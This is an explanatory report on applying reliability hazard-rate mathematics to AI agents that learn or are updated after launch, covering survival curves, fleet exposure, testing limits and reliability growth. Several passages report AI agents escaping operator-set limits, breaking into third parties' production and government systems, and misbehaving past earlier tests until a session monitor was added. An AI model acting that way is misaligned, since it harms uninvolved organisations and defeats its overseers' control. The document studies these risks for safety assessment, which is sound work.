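# Changing hazard rates in AI systems that learn, self-modify or gain capabilities after launch

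## What a hazard rate is and what it counts

In reliability engineering, a hazard rate is the chance that something fails in the next unit of time or use, given that it has not failed yet. Insurers worked out the mathematics in the nineteenth century to price cover for ships and lives, and engineers later applied it to pumps, aircraft and software. Since about 2025, researchers have also applied it to AI agents, programs built on language models that use tools and carry out tasks in many steps. Unlike a pump, an agent can change after launch, either because people modify it or because it modifies itself. It may gain a memory of past work, new weights (the numbers a model learns in training), extra tools or wider permissions.

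If such a system has run for a year without a serious failure, the chance of one in the next year can range from under 10% to over 50% under ordinary assumptions. Most of that spread comes from what one assumes about the hazard rate.

### Hazard, survival and cumulative hazard

NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, compares the hazard rate to a speedometer reading. The rate applies to a single instant and only to units that have not yet failed.

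Two other quantities go with it. The survival probability S(t) is the chance of no failure up to time t. The cumulative hazard H(t) is the hazard rate added up from the start to time t. The link between them is

S(t) = exp(-H(t)),

so the chance of at least one failure by time t is 1 - exp(-H(t)). The exponential comes from multiplication. To survive a year, a system must survive every small slice of that year. The chance of surviving a slice is one minus the hazard in it, and the product of many such factors, each close to one, is e raised to minus the sum of the hazards.

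A system with a constant hazard of 0.02 per month has a cumulative hazard of 0.24 after twelve months. Its survival probability is then exp(-0.24), or 0.79, and the chance of at least one failure is 21%. A system whose hazard rises steadily from zero to 0.04 per month over the same year also has a cumulative hazard of 0.24, so it has the same chance of a failure-free first year. But it starts the second year with twice the hazard of the first system, and its hazard is still rising.

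### The Weibull curve and the bathtub

Engineers often describe such differences with a curve that the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull introduced in 1951:

S(t) = exp(-(t/s)^k).

The scale s stretches or shrinks the time axis. At t = s, the cumulative hazard is 1 and 37% of units survive. IEEE's *Weibull distribution* explains that the hazard falls over time if the shape k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. The table compares three systems that have the same 21% chance of failing in the first year but different values of k.

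| Shape k | Failure in year 1 | Failure in year 2, after one clean year | Failure in year 5, after four clean years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (falling) | 21% | 9% | 6% |
| 1 (constant) | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| 2 (rising) | 21% | 51% | 88% |

Nobody could tell these systems apart from the bare fact of a clean first year.

Work on AI agents now uses the same curve, with t standing for progress through a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains that the hazard rises as the agent gets further into the task if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. Hidden differences in difficulty between tasks, which statisticians call frailty, can also pull a fitted k below 1.

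A Weibull hazard moves in only one direction, but the hazard of many products follows a three-part path that engineers call the bathtub curve. During the burn-in period, which lasts several weeks to a few months according to NIST, the hazard starts high and drops quickly as weak units fail and early faults are discovered. It then stays flat for a long period, in which most systems spend most of their lives. During the final period, called wear-out, the hazard rises again as materials degrade.

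*Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a post on the OECD's AI policy blog, applies the bathtub curve to AI. Its example of an early failure is Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that began posting offensive tweets in 2016. The flat stretch corresponds to failures on unexpected inputs, and the wear-out phase to a growing difference between new data and the data the system learned from. The post gives an incident or two for each phase but no failure rates, so its bathtub curve is only an analogy. More usefully, the post observes that new risks can enter at many points in the life of an AI system, producing "multiple, sequential and partly overlapped" bathtubs. A system that receives a major update every month might never reach the flat stretch.

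NIST also points out that a series of short periods, each with a constant rate, can approximate any hazard curve. A constant rate is therefore a fair description of almost any system over a short enough period, but people can disagree about how far into the future to extend it.

### Clocks

Every hazard rate is counted on some scale, such as hours of operation or number of flights, and the choice of scale matters. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) suggests that a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour for aircraft flight control, because failures that threaten safety are most likely at take-off and landing.

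Time for an AI system can be measured in at least four ways. The first is by progress within a task. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) follows agents for up to 20 steps and defines the hazard at each step as the chance that the agent then makes the claim that ends its run, given that it has not done so earlier. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, also measures progress within a task, but in the minutes a human would need for the same work. The second measure is days since launch, which is the one to use for the question about next year. The third is the number of updates, since the hazard may jump when a new version arrives and stay level until the next one. When a system changes itself and keeps the change, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend treating the change as a repair with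 its own version number, so that engineers can compare failures before and after it. The fourth measure is total use across all copies.

A hazard rate can fall per task while it rises per month. If all copies of an agent together perform 100,000 tasks in January, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a serious failure, the cumulative hazard for the month is 0.1 and the chance of at least one failure is about 10%. Suppose that by December the developer has cut the chance per task to one in four million, but customers now give the agent a million tasks a month. The monthly cumulative hazard is then 0.25 and the chance of at least one failure is 22%, more than twice what it was in January.

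Hazard can likewise fall on the step clock while rising on the update clock. An agent might be most likely to go wrong in the first few steps of a task, when it settles on a plan, so that its hazard falls as the task proceeds. An update that gives it more powerful tools could still raise the hazard at every step.

### Exposure, one copy and the fleet

Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have happened, such as miles driven, hours of work or tool calls. Dividing the number of failures by exposure gives a rate, and ranking systems by rate instead of by count can reverse their order. Pan and colleagues analyse cases in which self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo recorded 224 cases and Zoox 58, but Zoox had 0.593 per thousand miles, about seven times Waymo's 0.083.

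When an agent can retry a task, each attempt adds exposure. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) models a run as a series of attempts. Any attempt may end in proper completion, a safe stop or an "escape", which is an action with an effect outside the limits the operator set. If each attempt carries a 1% chance of escape and nothing else can end the run, the chance of escape is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. If each attempt also carries a 1% chance of proper completion, the chance of escape never exceeds 50%, however many attempts the operator allows, because finishing the task ends the exposure.

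A hazard that looks negligible for one copy can be substantial across a fleet. Civil aviation requires some critical systems to fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. For AI agents, Bouke gives the chance that at least one of N copies escapes as 1 - (1 - F)^N, where F is the chance that a single copy escapes during its whole run. If F is one in a thousand and there are a thousand copies, the chance of at least one escape is 63%.

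The formula assumes that the copies fail independently, which is doubtful for copies of the same model. They share weights and often an environment, so an input that makes one fail may make them all fail. Without assuming independence, Bouke bounds the chance of at least one escape between F and the smaller of 1 and N times F, which is 0.1% to 100% in this example. The expected number of escaping copies is one in every case, but dependence affects whether failures happen separately or together. When the concern is catastrophe, a rare day on which a thousand copies fail at once may be much worse than scattered single failures.

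### What counts as a failure

NIST leaves the definition of failure to the engineer and the customer. For AI systems, failures can range from minor unsafe actions to irreversible catastrophes. A minor unsafe action might be an agent opening a file it has no permission to read, with no harm to anyone. More serious failures harm people or organisations outside the system, though someone can usually repair the damage. Irreversible catastrophes include mass deaths or a permanent loss of human control. Developers' disclosures between May and September 2026, which Bouke summarises, show that one set of tests can produce events of different severity. Agents built themselves an improvised message board and also broke into a third party's production systems.

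Even for a single event, one must decide whether to count attempts or only effects. Bouke splits the hazard of escape into the chance that the agent tries something out of bounds and the chance that the boundary lets it through. If an agent tries once in a hundred tasks and the boundary fails once in a thousand tries, the escape rate is one in 100,000 tasks. Counting attempts instead of escapes in the same logs gives a rate a thousand times higher. Pan and colleagues think an agent that stops and asks a human for help should count as a success, even though the task remains undone.

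A failure rate does not account for severity. Pan and colleagues approximate risk as the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity, and warn that most agent failures are benign while a few are catastrophic. If violations halve while their average severity triples, risk rises by half even though the failure rate has fallen.

NIST reserves "hazard rate" for the first failure of a unit that nobody repairs. For a system that is repaired after a failure and keeps running, it prefers "repair rate" or "rate of occurrence of failures". These terms suit minor AI failures. NIST's definition of "hazard rate" does fit an irreversible catastrophe, since only the first one matters.

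### Observed frequency and degree of belief

A developer who logs 200 violations in a million tool calls has an observed frequency of violations. An event that has never happened has no such frequency, so a rate for it is a degree of belief that depends on the estimator's evidence and assumptions.

Littlewood and Strigini calculated how a failure-free record should change an observer's belief about a system's reliability. They assume that the failure rate is constant but unknown and that the observer has no prior opinion about it. After a failure-free time t0, the chance of surviving a further time t is then t0/(t0 + t), which is one half when t equals t0. On these assumptions, a system that has run for a year without failure has a 50% chance of failing in the next year, and a system would need a billion failure-free hours to have a 50% chance of surviving a billion more.

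Prior beliefs can change that figure substantially. Their general formula is ((b + t0)/(b + t0 + t))^a, where a and b describe what the observer believed beforehand. When a = 1, b acts as failure-free time credited to the system in advance. An observer who credits the system with nine such years, perhaps because of its design or the record of similar systems, gets a 9% chance of failure next year instead of 50% from the same operating data.

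Cruder rules can mislead because their answers depend on the unit of time chosen. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of another success after n successes in a row at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If the clean year counts as one trial, the chance of failure next year is 33%. If it counts as twelve monthly trials, the chance of at least one failure in the next twelve months is 48%, and with daily trials the chance over the next year is 50%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a correction for this naive use of the rule.

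In classical statistics, which doesn't use prior beliefs, a year without failures reveals little about the failure rate. A system with a true rate of three failures a year would still have a 5% chance of a year with none, so at the usual 95% confidence level the record rules out only rates above three. That 95% is how often the method would give a true bound if it were repeated many times. In the Bayesian approach, which updates a prior belief using the evidence, 95% confidence means a 95% probability that the rate is below a given value. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calls these meanings "radically different", though people base decisions on both.

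Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that they would now put much more weight on doubt about the assumptions than they did in their earlier paper. For a system that changes, an obvious doubt is whether last year's record still describes it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) addresses a version of this problem for self-driving cars that move from autumn and winter driving to spring and summer on the same roads. In its method, the assessor must state a probability that the new conditions are no worse than the old before using the old record as evidence. An agent that received a new tool in June requires a similar judgement, which people make differently depending on how they expect the hazard to behave.

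There are four views of how the hazard rate changes over time. Some hold that it is constant, or close enough that anyone who assumes otherwise should give a reason. Others expect it to fall, because weak units fail early and developers fix the faults that use reveals. A third view, borrowed from ageing machinery, is that the rate rises with a kind of wear, as the world becomes less like what the system learned, until someone retrains or replaces the system. The fourth and most worrying view is that the rate rises because the system gains capabilities, permissions or knowledge of its own situation, in which case retraining or replacing it may not bring the rate back down.

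## The case for a constant failure rate

An agent is probably no more dangerous in its tenth month after launch than in its second if its weights, tools and permissions stay the same, its memory resets after every task, and the same kinds of customers bring it the same kinds of work.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) sets out the reasoning for ordinary software. Unlike hardware, which wears out, a program has its faults from the first day and fails when an input triggers one. Suppose every input has the same small chance p of causing a failure, and K inputs arrive each day. The chance of at least one failure in t days is then 1 - (1 - p)^(Kt), which is almost exactly 1 - exp(-Kpt), the probability of failure under a constant hazard of Kp per day. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million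 chance of a serious failure, has a hazard of 0.001 per day and a 31% chance of at least one serious failure in a year.

The failure rate can be constant even if some inputs are riskier than others. If requests arrive at random from a stable mix of easy and hard ones, p, the probability that a request fails, is the average over the mix. Littlewood and Strigini describe a program as starting with a finite number of faults, some of which cause failures far more often than others. If nobody repairs these faults, their rates still add up to a constant total.

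A constant rate also requires estimating only one number. This matters when failures are rare, because a record with no failures cannot show whether the hazard rose or fell. Evidence that the hazard is rising must then come from elsewhere, such as a change to the system. Over a short enough period, the choice between a constant and a changing rate hardly matters, because even a hazard that doubles every 90 days rises by less than 6% in a week.

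Safety engineers have long written their targets as failures per hour. The billion-hour requirement for civil aircraft has this form, and Littlewood and Strigini mention a processor for urban trains whose chance of failure must stay below one in a trillion per hour. This custom gives the constant model little support, because a target sets only an upper limit and the hazard rate can vary below it. Engineers also use other measures where they fit better. An emergency shutdown system acts only when something else has gone wrong, so its target is usually a chance of failure each time it has to act.

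### Ord's half-life for AI agents

The best-known constant-rate model of AI agents comes from Ord, who used data from METR, a research nonprofit that measures what agents can do on their own. METR tested agents on 170 tasks, including many in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. It measured each task's length by how long a human needed to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

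Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human task time. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The horizon for any other success rate p is the half-life multiplied by ln(p)/ln(0.5), which is 0.322 for 80% and about 1/70 for 99%. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks, 80% of 19-minute tasks, and 99% of 52-second tasks, where each length is the time a human would take.

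Ord explained this by modelling a long task as a chain of subtasks, where failing any one means failing the whole task. On this model, an agent three hours into a task is no more likely to fail in the next minute than one that has just started. Ord thought this would be surprising in a reasoning system, and took it as a hint that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. The exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one free parameter instead of two. Ord claimed only that the data gave no good reason to assume the rate changed systematically, not that it was exactly constant, and asked for a formal statistical comparison.

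Some of the numbers fitted the model only loosely even then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to the predicted 0.322, given the noise. The humans in METR's data fitted the model less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate predicts about 6% success at twelve hours, but their success rate was still above 20%.

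Later models fit the prediction less well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, using METR's data file, gives 80% horizons between 0.10 and 0.23 times the 50% horizons for six models released between November 2025 and April 2026. The uncertainty for any single model is large, but all six ratios are below the 0.322 that a constant failure rate predicts. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in February 2026 after a refit with a Weibull curve.

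Tasks of the same length are also less alike than the simple model assumes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would succeed all six times on only about one task in 64.

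In Ord's model, time restarts with each task, so even a perfect fit would not have settled whether an agent becomes more dangerous after launch. Most failures in METR's data are also harmless, because the agent just doesn't finish the task. Ord pointed out that if the horizons at every success rate lengthen by the same factor, the hazard must have fallen by that factor at every point in the task. METR's trend at the time therefore implied that the hazard halved every seven months across successive generations of models.

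### What a clean record shows

The bound of three failures a year after a year without failures follows from a general rule. If a system fails at a constant rate r per unit of exposure, its chance of getting through n units without a failure is exp(-rn). Setting exp(-rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln(20), or about 2.996, so with no failures in n units, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

If n tool calls produce no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/n, which is three per 10,000 after 10,000 calls. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. At 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n. After a single violation, the 95% bound rises to 4.7/n. Lowering the bound by a factor of ten always takes ten times as many calls without a violation.

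The formula treats all exposure alike, so a hundred agents that run for 30 days count the same as ten agents that run for 300 days, at 3,000 agent-days each way. The two records are equally informative if the hazard is constant, but not if it might change with age, because the first has no data on agents older than 30 days. The formula also assumes that the agents fail independently.

### Why testing cannot establish very low rates

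To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would need three billion hours without a failure. Butler and Finelli considered a similar case, a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With ten copies on test, the average wait for the first failure would be about 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it would be 114 years. A sound statistical estimate needs more than one failure, so the test would have to run even longer.

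By one estimate, testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive aircraft system. AI agents are much cheaper to copy, and a million of them running continuously would accumulate three billion hours in 125 days. But those hours count as separate tests only if the agents meet different situations, and running a million agents on varied real work looks more like deployment than testing.

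Running tests faster than real use could also make the testing feasible. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives only one input a day in real use, and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 1.3 years. With one input a month, it drops to 16 days. They doubted that this would help much in practice, because systems that receive inputs rarely usually take longer to process each one, and someone must also check each answer. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that faster and cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation and the procedure that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted. This seems a serious problem for agents, whose worst failures may depend on details of the real world that a simulation leaves out.

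Repairing faults during the test doesn't make the test practical either. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier debugging experiment to extrapolate how quickly failures became rarer in six programs. By that extrapolation, finding the last fault that kept each program from meeting the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

A Bayesian can start from a strong prior belief instead, but then the conclusion depends almost entirely on that belief. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an observer wants an even chance that a system will run for a million hours before failing, but is prepared to test it for only a thousand. The observer essentially has to believe the system has that chance before the test begins.

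None of this implies a fixed numerical limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated, which depends on the system and on how much evidence it is practical to collect. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that even sympathetic writers attributed such a limit to them, often a failure chance of one in 10,000 or 100,000 each time the system has to act. Meanwhile the requirements had become stricter. On the same measure, the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant had needed a failure chance of one in ten million, and the one proposed for a newer British reactor needed one in a billion. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a similar tension in IEC 61508, an international safety standard that highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

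All these calculations assume a constant rate, which is the favourable case. Butler and Finelli note that if the chance of failure per input changed over time, testers would have to estimate it separately for each age of the system, and this would take even more testing. For catastrophic failures, simplicity is a reason to use the constant model in calculations, but testing is unlikely to confirm that the rate is both constant and low enough.

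### Carrying confidence from one version to the next

Developers often replace an agent after a few months. If every new version started with no record, none would build up a long one, so it matters how much of the old version's record still counts.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, studied the replacement of systems such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. In their method, an assessor states only a few beliefs, and the calculation finds the highest average chance of failure consistent with them. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any test of the new system, the worst case is an average failure chance of 11%. The method assumes that the new system always fails if either belief is wrong, and the 1% and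 10% doubts add up to 11%.

Ten demands on the new system without a failure bring the worst case down to 0.5%, and a thousand bring it to just above one in 1,000. It stays at about that level however many more tests the new system passes, because the assessor has said nothing to suggest that either system is better than that. If the assessor also gives the old system a 50% chance of having no faults, 10,000 clean tests bring the worst case down to about four in 100,000. Such a belief would be hard to justify for an agent built on a language model.

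Littlewood and colleagues show that using beliefs about the old version's failure rate as the prior for the new version is too optimistic, even if the new version is certain to be at least as good. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure chance is about one in 1,000. After 100,000 clean tests of the new system, reusing the old beliefs gives an expected failure chance of about 0.9 in 100,000, while the worst case consistent with those beliefs is 2.6 in 100,000. A clean run practically rules out a very bad system, because such a system would soon fail a test. But an update may turn a very bad system into a moderately bad one, which is more likely to pass every test and fail later.

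The old record can also lose most of its value as evidence when only the surroundings change. In the seasonal driving example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, the assessor is 90% confident that summer conditions are no worse than winter ones. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then provide about as much evidence as 120 such scenarios in summer. More winter driving adds less and less evidence, because it does not resolve the assessor's doubt about how the seasons compare. The car stays the same in this example, and the method does not yet cover software updates.

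Operators can also build confidence in stages. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), an aircraft type can enter service without a prediction for its whole life, as long as there is confidence in the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they support a claim about the next six months with a larger fleet. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a similar scheme for self-driving cars, which limits early deployment while evidence accumulates. This seems the most sensible use of a clean record, but it depends on each stage resembling the one before.

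### A hundred agents for 300 days

Suppose a company runs a hundred agents for 300 days and none has a serious failure. That is 30,000 agent-days, so if the failure rate is constant, its 95% upper bound is 3/30,000, or one failure per 10,000 agent-days. At that upper bound, the expected number of failures would be three if the same agents ran for another 300 days.

Now suppose that the hazard doubles every 90 days, so that t days after launch it is h × 2^(t/90), where h is the hazard at launch. A clean record still limits the cumulative hazard of the first 300 days, summed over all the agents, to 3. But the hazard on each day of the second period is 2^(300/90), or 10.08, times the hazard 300 days earlier. The cumulative hazard rises by the same factor, so the clean record is consistent with up to 30 expected failures in the second period.

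| At the 95% bound | Constant rate | Doubling every 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures, first 300 days | 3 | 3 |
| Failures per 10,000 agent-days, at launch | 1 | 0.25 |
| Failures per 10,000 agent-days, day 300 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Failures per 10,000 agent-days, day 600 | 1 | 26 |
| Expected failures, second 300 days | 3 | 30 |

Both columns give a 5% chance of a first period without failures, so the record is not evidence for one over the other. The factor of ten comes entirely from the assumption about growth.

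A defender of the constant model can fairly object that the 90-day doubling is invented. No obvious mechanism would cause it in a frozen agent in steady use, though it would be more plausible for an agent that gets new tools every month. Slow growth also changes the bound only slightly. If the hazard took three years to double, the bound for the second period would be 3.6 instead of 3. In general, when the record and the forecast cover equal periods of length T and the hazard doubles every D days, the constant model's bound is too low by a factor of 2^(T/D).

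A shorter forecast reduces the error but doesn't remove it. For the next 30 days, the bound is 0.3 expected failures under the constant model and 0.87 under the doubling model. The company could instead use only its latest 30 days of data, during which the doubling hazard would have grown by only 26%. But that leaves 3,000 agent-days of evidence, which raises the bound for the next 30 days to three expected failures. A window short enough for the hazard to be nearly constant may therefore contain too little exposure to bound the rate of a rare failure tightly.

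A constant failure rate remains a defensible assumption for a version whose weights, memory, tools and permissions are all frozen. The mix of tasks must also stay much the same. It can change if users learn to trust the agent with riskier jobs or attackers discover what works. The forecast period should be short compared with the time in which the hazard could plausibly double. Analysts should also measure exposure in the unit for which the rate is steady, which is likely to be requests rather than months if use is growing.

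Independence is harder to establish. Salako and Muhammad study a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene. Even under fixed operating conditions, they describe successive decisions as approximately independent at best, since one moment on the road leads into the next. The same is true of the steps in an agent's task. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives assessors a way to include doubts about independence in the calculation and see how much confidence they lose. Pan and colleagues hold that earlier evidence may no longer be valid when the system itself changes. The constant model then needs a new argument that the new version fails no more often than the old one.

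## The case that the failure rate falls with use and repair

Developers often change a system because something has gone wrong with it, and a repair should make it fail less often. Repair is the main reason to expect the hazard rate to fall, but the rate can also fall because weak units drop out of a fleet and operators get better at running it. An update preserves some of these improvements better than others.

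### Burn-in, repair and what operators learn

Suppose a company sets up 1,000 agents and gives 100 of them the wrong permissions by mistake. The misconfigured agents have a hazard of 0.2 per week and the others 0.002, and the company shuts down any agent that fails. The average hazard of the agents still running falls from 0.022 per week at the start to 0.005 after ten weeks and 0.0024 after twenty. It falls because the company has shut down most of the misconfigured agents, not because any agent has become safer.

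This is burn-in, which electronics manufacturers induce deliberately by running new components for a while before shipping them. It works only if the units differ. Burn-in can remove badly configured agents, or perhaps ones whose behaviour has drifted, but it cannot remove a fault in the model's weights, because every copy shares them. Burn-in starts again when customers set up a new version.

A repair helps every copy that receives it, including copies that have never failed, and it lasts as long as the repaired part stays in place.

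Operators can also lower the failure rate without changing the system. They find out which jobs an agent does badly, give those to people, write clearer instructions and check the work where it tends to go wrong. Some of this knowledge carries over to the next version, but it loses value if that version fails in different ways.

### The argument for gradual release

If use reveals faults that developers then fix, there is a case for deploying AI early, while a failure does little damage. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, calls its version of this "iterative deployment". In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI calls for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". It also argues for a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do intellectual work about as well as a person, so that people can work out what they want "while the stakes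 are relatively low".

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" if AI progresses through a continuous series of systems, because developers can learn from the current system how to make the next one safe. OpenAI now expects this kind of progress. If a world-changing system were instead going to arrive in one jump, the only way to practise would be to treat today's weaker systems with more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first held back.

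OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent example. OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access to a model that can work alone for very long periods, and the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions and can pause them. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged all the misses to be low-severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

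The loop seems to have worked here, at least for the faults that started it. But the replay used situations in which OpenAI already knew the model had misbehaved, and several weeks is a short record. Even six weeks without a serious failure would rule out only rates above one every two weeks, at 95% confidence.

The case for learning through use also depends on how much harm each failure does. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report of a New York Times story, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended iterative deployment at a conference in November 2026. He said that the only known way to make the technology safe is to face reality. He also described as lessons the incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of several companies and of government. Those organisations had not agreed to take part, and it is hard to call the stakes low when failures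 affect them.

Finding a fault in a system whose failures cost $1,000 each is much better than finding it in one whose failures cost $1 million, provided that the two systems share the fault. The argument probably depends mainly on whether they do. OpenAI describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and expects that it may have to confine some future systems to trusted users or restricted settings. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that structured safety arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

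Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that the burden of proof in the company's 2025 statement subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A record of successful repairs does not answer this, because the objection concerns faults that nobody has seen yet.

### How reliability-growth models work

Engineers have modelled the effect of repair for decades, under the name "reliability growth". The simplest model assumes a program has a fixed set of faults, each causing failures at its own rate. It also assumes that whenever a fault causes a failure, developers remove it completely and change nothing else.

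A fault that causes failures at rate r per day is still present after t days with probability exp(-rt), so on average it contributes r × exp(-rt) to the failure rate on that day. Adding up these contributions gives the program's expected failure rate.

Suppose a program has thirty faults. Ten of them each cause a failure every 10 days on average, ten every 100 days, and ten every 1,000 days. The program starts with 1.11 failures per day, and the ten most frequent faults cause 1 of those 1.11. The first failure therefore has a 90% chance of coming from one of these ten, so developers usually find them first without targeting them.

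| Days of use | Faults found and fixed, on average | Failures per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 30 | 12.4 | 0.13 |
| 300 | 22.1 | 0.012 |
| 3,000 | 29.5 | 0.0005 |

About 12 faults are found in the first 30 days and about seven in the last 2,700. Removing one of those seven also lowers the failure rate less, because it was causing a failure only once in several hundred days or more.

In practice nobody knows the individual rates, so engineers fit a curve to the total. A common choice is the power law

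N(t) = a × t^b,

where N(t) is the expected number of failures up to time t. The rate at time t is a × b × t^(b-1), which is the same as b × N(t)/t. If b is 0.5, for example, the current rate is half the average rate since the start. A value of b below 1 means that reliability is growing, 1 means a constant rate, and above 1 means that the system is getting worse. The rate follows the same kind of curve as a Weibull hazard, with b in the place of k. But the Weibull curve describes the wait for one failure, and the power law counts the repeated failures of a system that developers keep repairing.

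Two dates are enough for a rough estimate of b. Dividing N(t2) by N(t1) removes a, and taking logarithms gives

b = ln(N(t2)/N(t1)) / ln(t2/t1).

### Does software get safer with age?

Security researchers, who count vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit), have argued over whether real software follows such a curve. In 2004, Rescorla reported in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery in a given piece of software over long periods. If the rate was constant, years of finding and patching flaws might have done little to reduce the number remaining.

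In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter answered with better data on one system, the free operating system OpenBSD. They started with the version released in May 1998 and traced each flaw reported over the next seven and a half years back through the source code to find when it was introduced. 62% of these flaws were already in the starting version. At least 61% of the lines of code in the latest version also dated from the starting version, unchanged through 14 newer releases.

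People reported 58 flaws in this original code during the first 1,369 days and 28 during the next 1,369. The cumulative counts are therefore 58 and 86, and the second date is twice the first, so

b = ln(86/58) / ln(2) = 0.394 / 0.693 = 0.57.

If reports arrive independently, the 95% range for b is roughly 0.39 to 0.81, entirely below 1. The curve predicts 22 reports in the following 1,369 days, whereas a constant rate at the overall average would give 43. It also predicts that improvement will slow, with the rate falling to half its level at the end of the study only when the code is five times as old, 37 years after the start.

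The value of b depends heavily on the date from which time is measured. OpenBSD was first released about a year and a half before the study began, and its developers fixed numerous flaws in that time without reporting them. If time is measured from that release, the same 58 and 28 reports give a b of only about 0.13. The forecast for the next period barely changes, falling from 22 reports to 19, so it deserves more trust than b.

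Ozment and Schechter used a different growth model, the only one of seven they tried that passed their checks of fit and prediction. They estimated that the rate of reports fell from 0.051 to 0.024 per day and that people had found 68% of the original flaws. The power law also shows the rate falling, but its final rate of 0.018 per day is a quarter lower.

The researchers describe the decline as "anything but brisk". Half of the original flaws found during the study took more than 2.6 years to discover, and the downward trend became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year. OpenBSD was also a favourable case, since they chose it because its developers had long put security first. They could not adjust for how many people were searching for flaws, or how hard.

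In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. In both, the number of known flaws per line of code mostly fell from one release to the next, though the latest releases may look better than they are because people often take years to find a flaw. The density of flaws in newly written code rose and fell between releases without improving overall, and Shi and colleagues conclude that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code. The gains came from repairing old code, so they are more encouraging for a system that keeps most of its parts than for one that replaces them.

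### The quiet period after release

Other evidence suggests that the danger from attackers can rise at first. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) studied 700 releases of 38 widely used programs, including operating systems, browsers and servers. For each release, they compared the wait from release to the first publicly reported exploitable flaw with the wait from that flaw to the next. The first wait was longer in 62% of releases, compared with the about half expected if discoveries came at a constant rate. The median first wait was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54.

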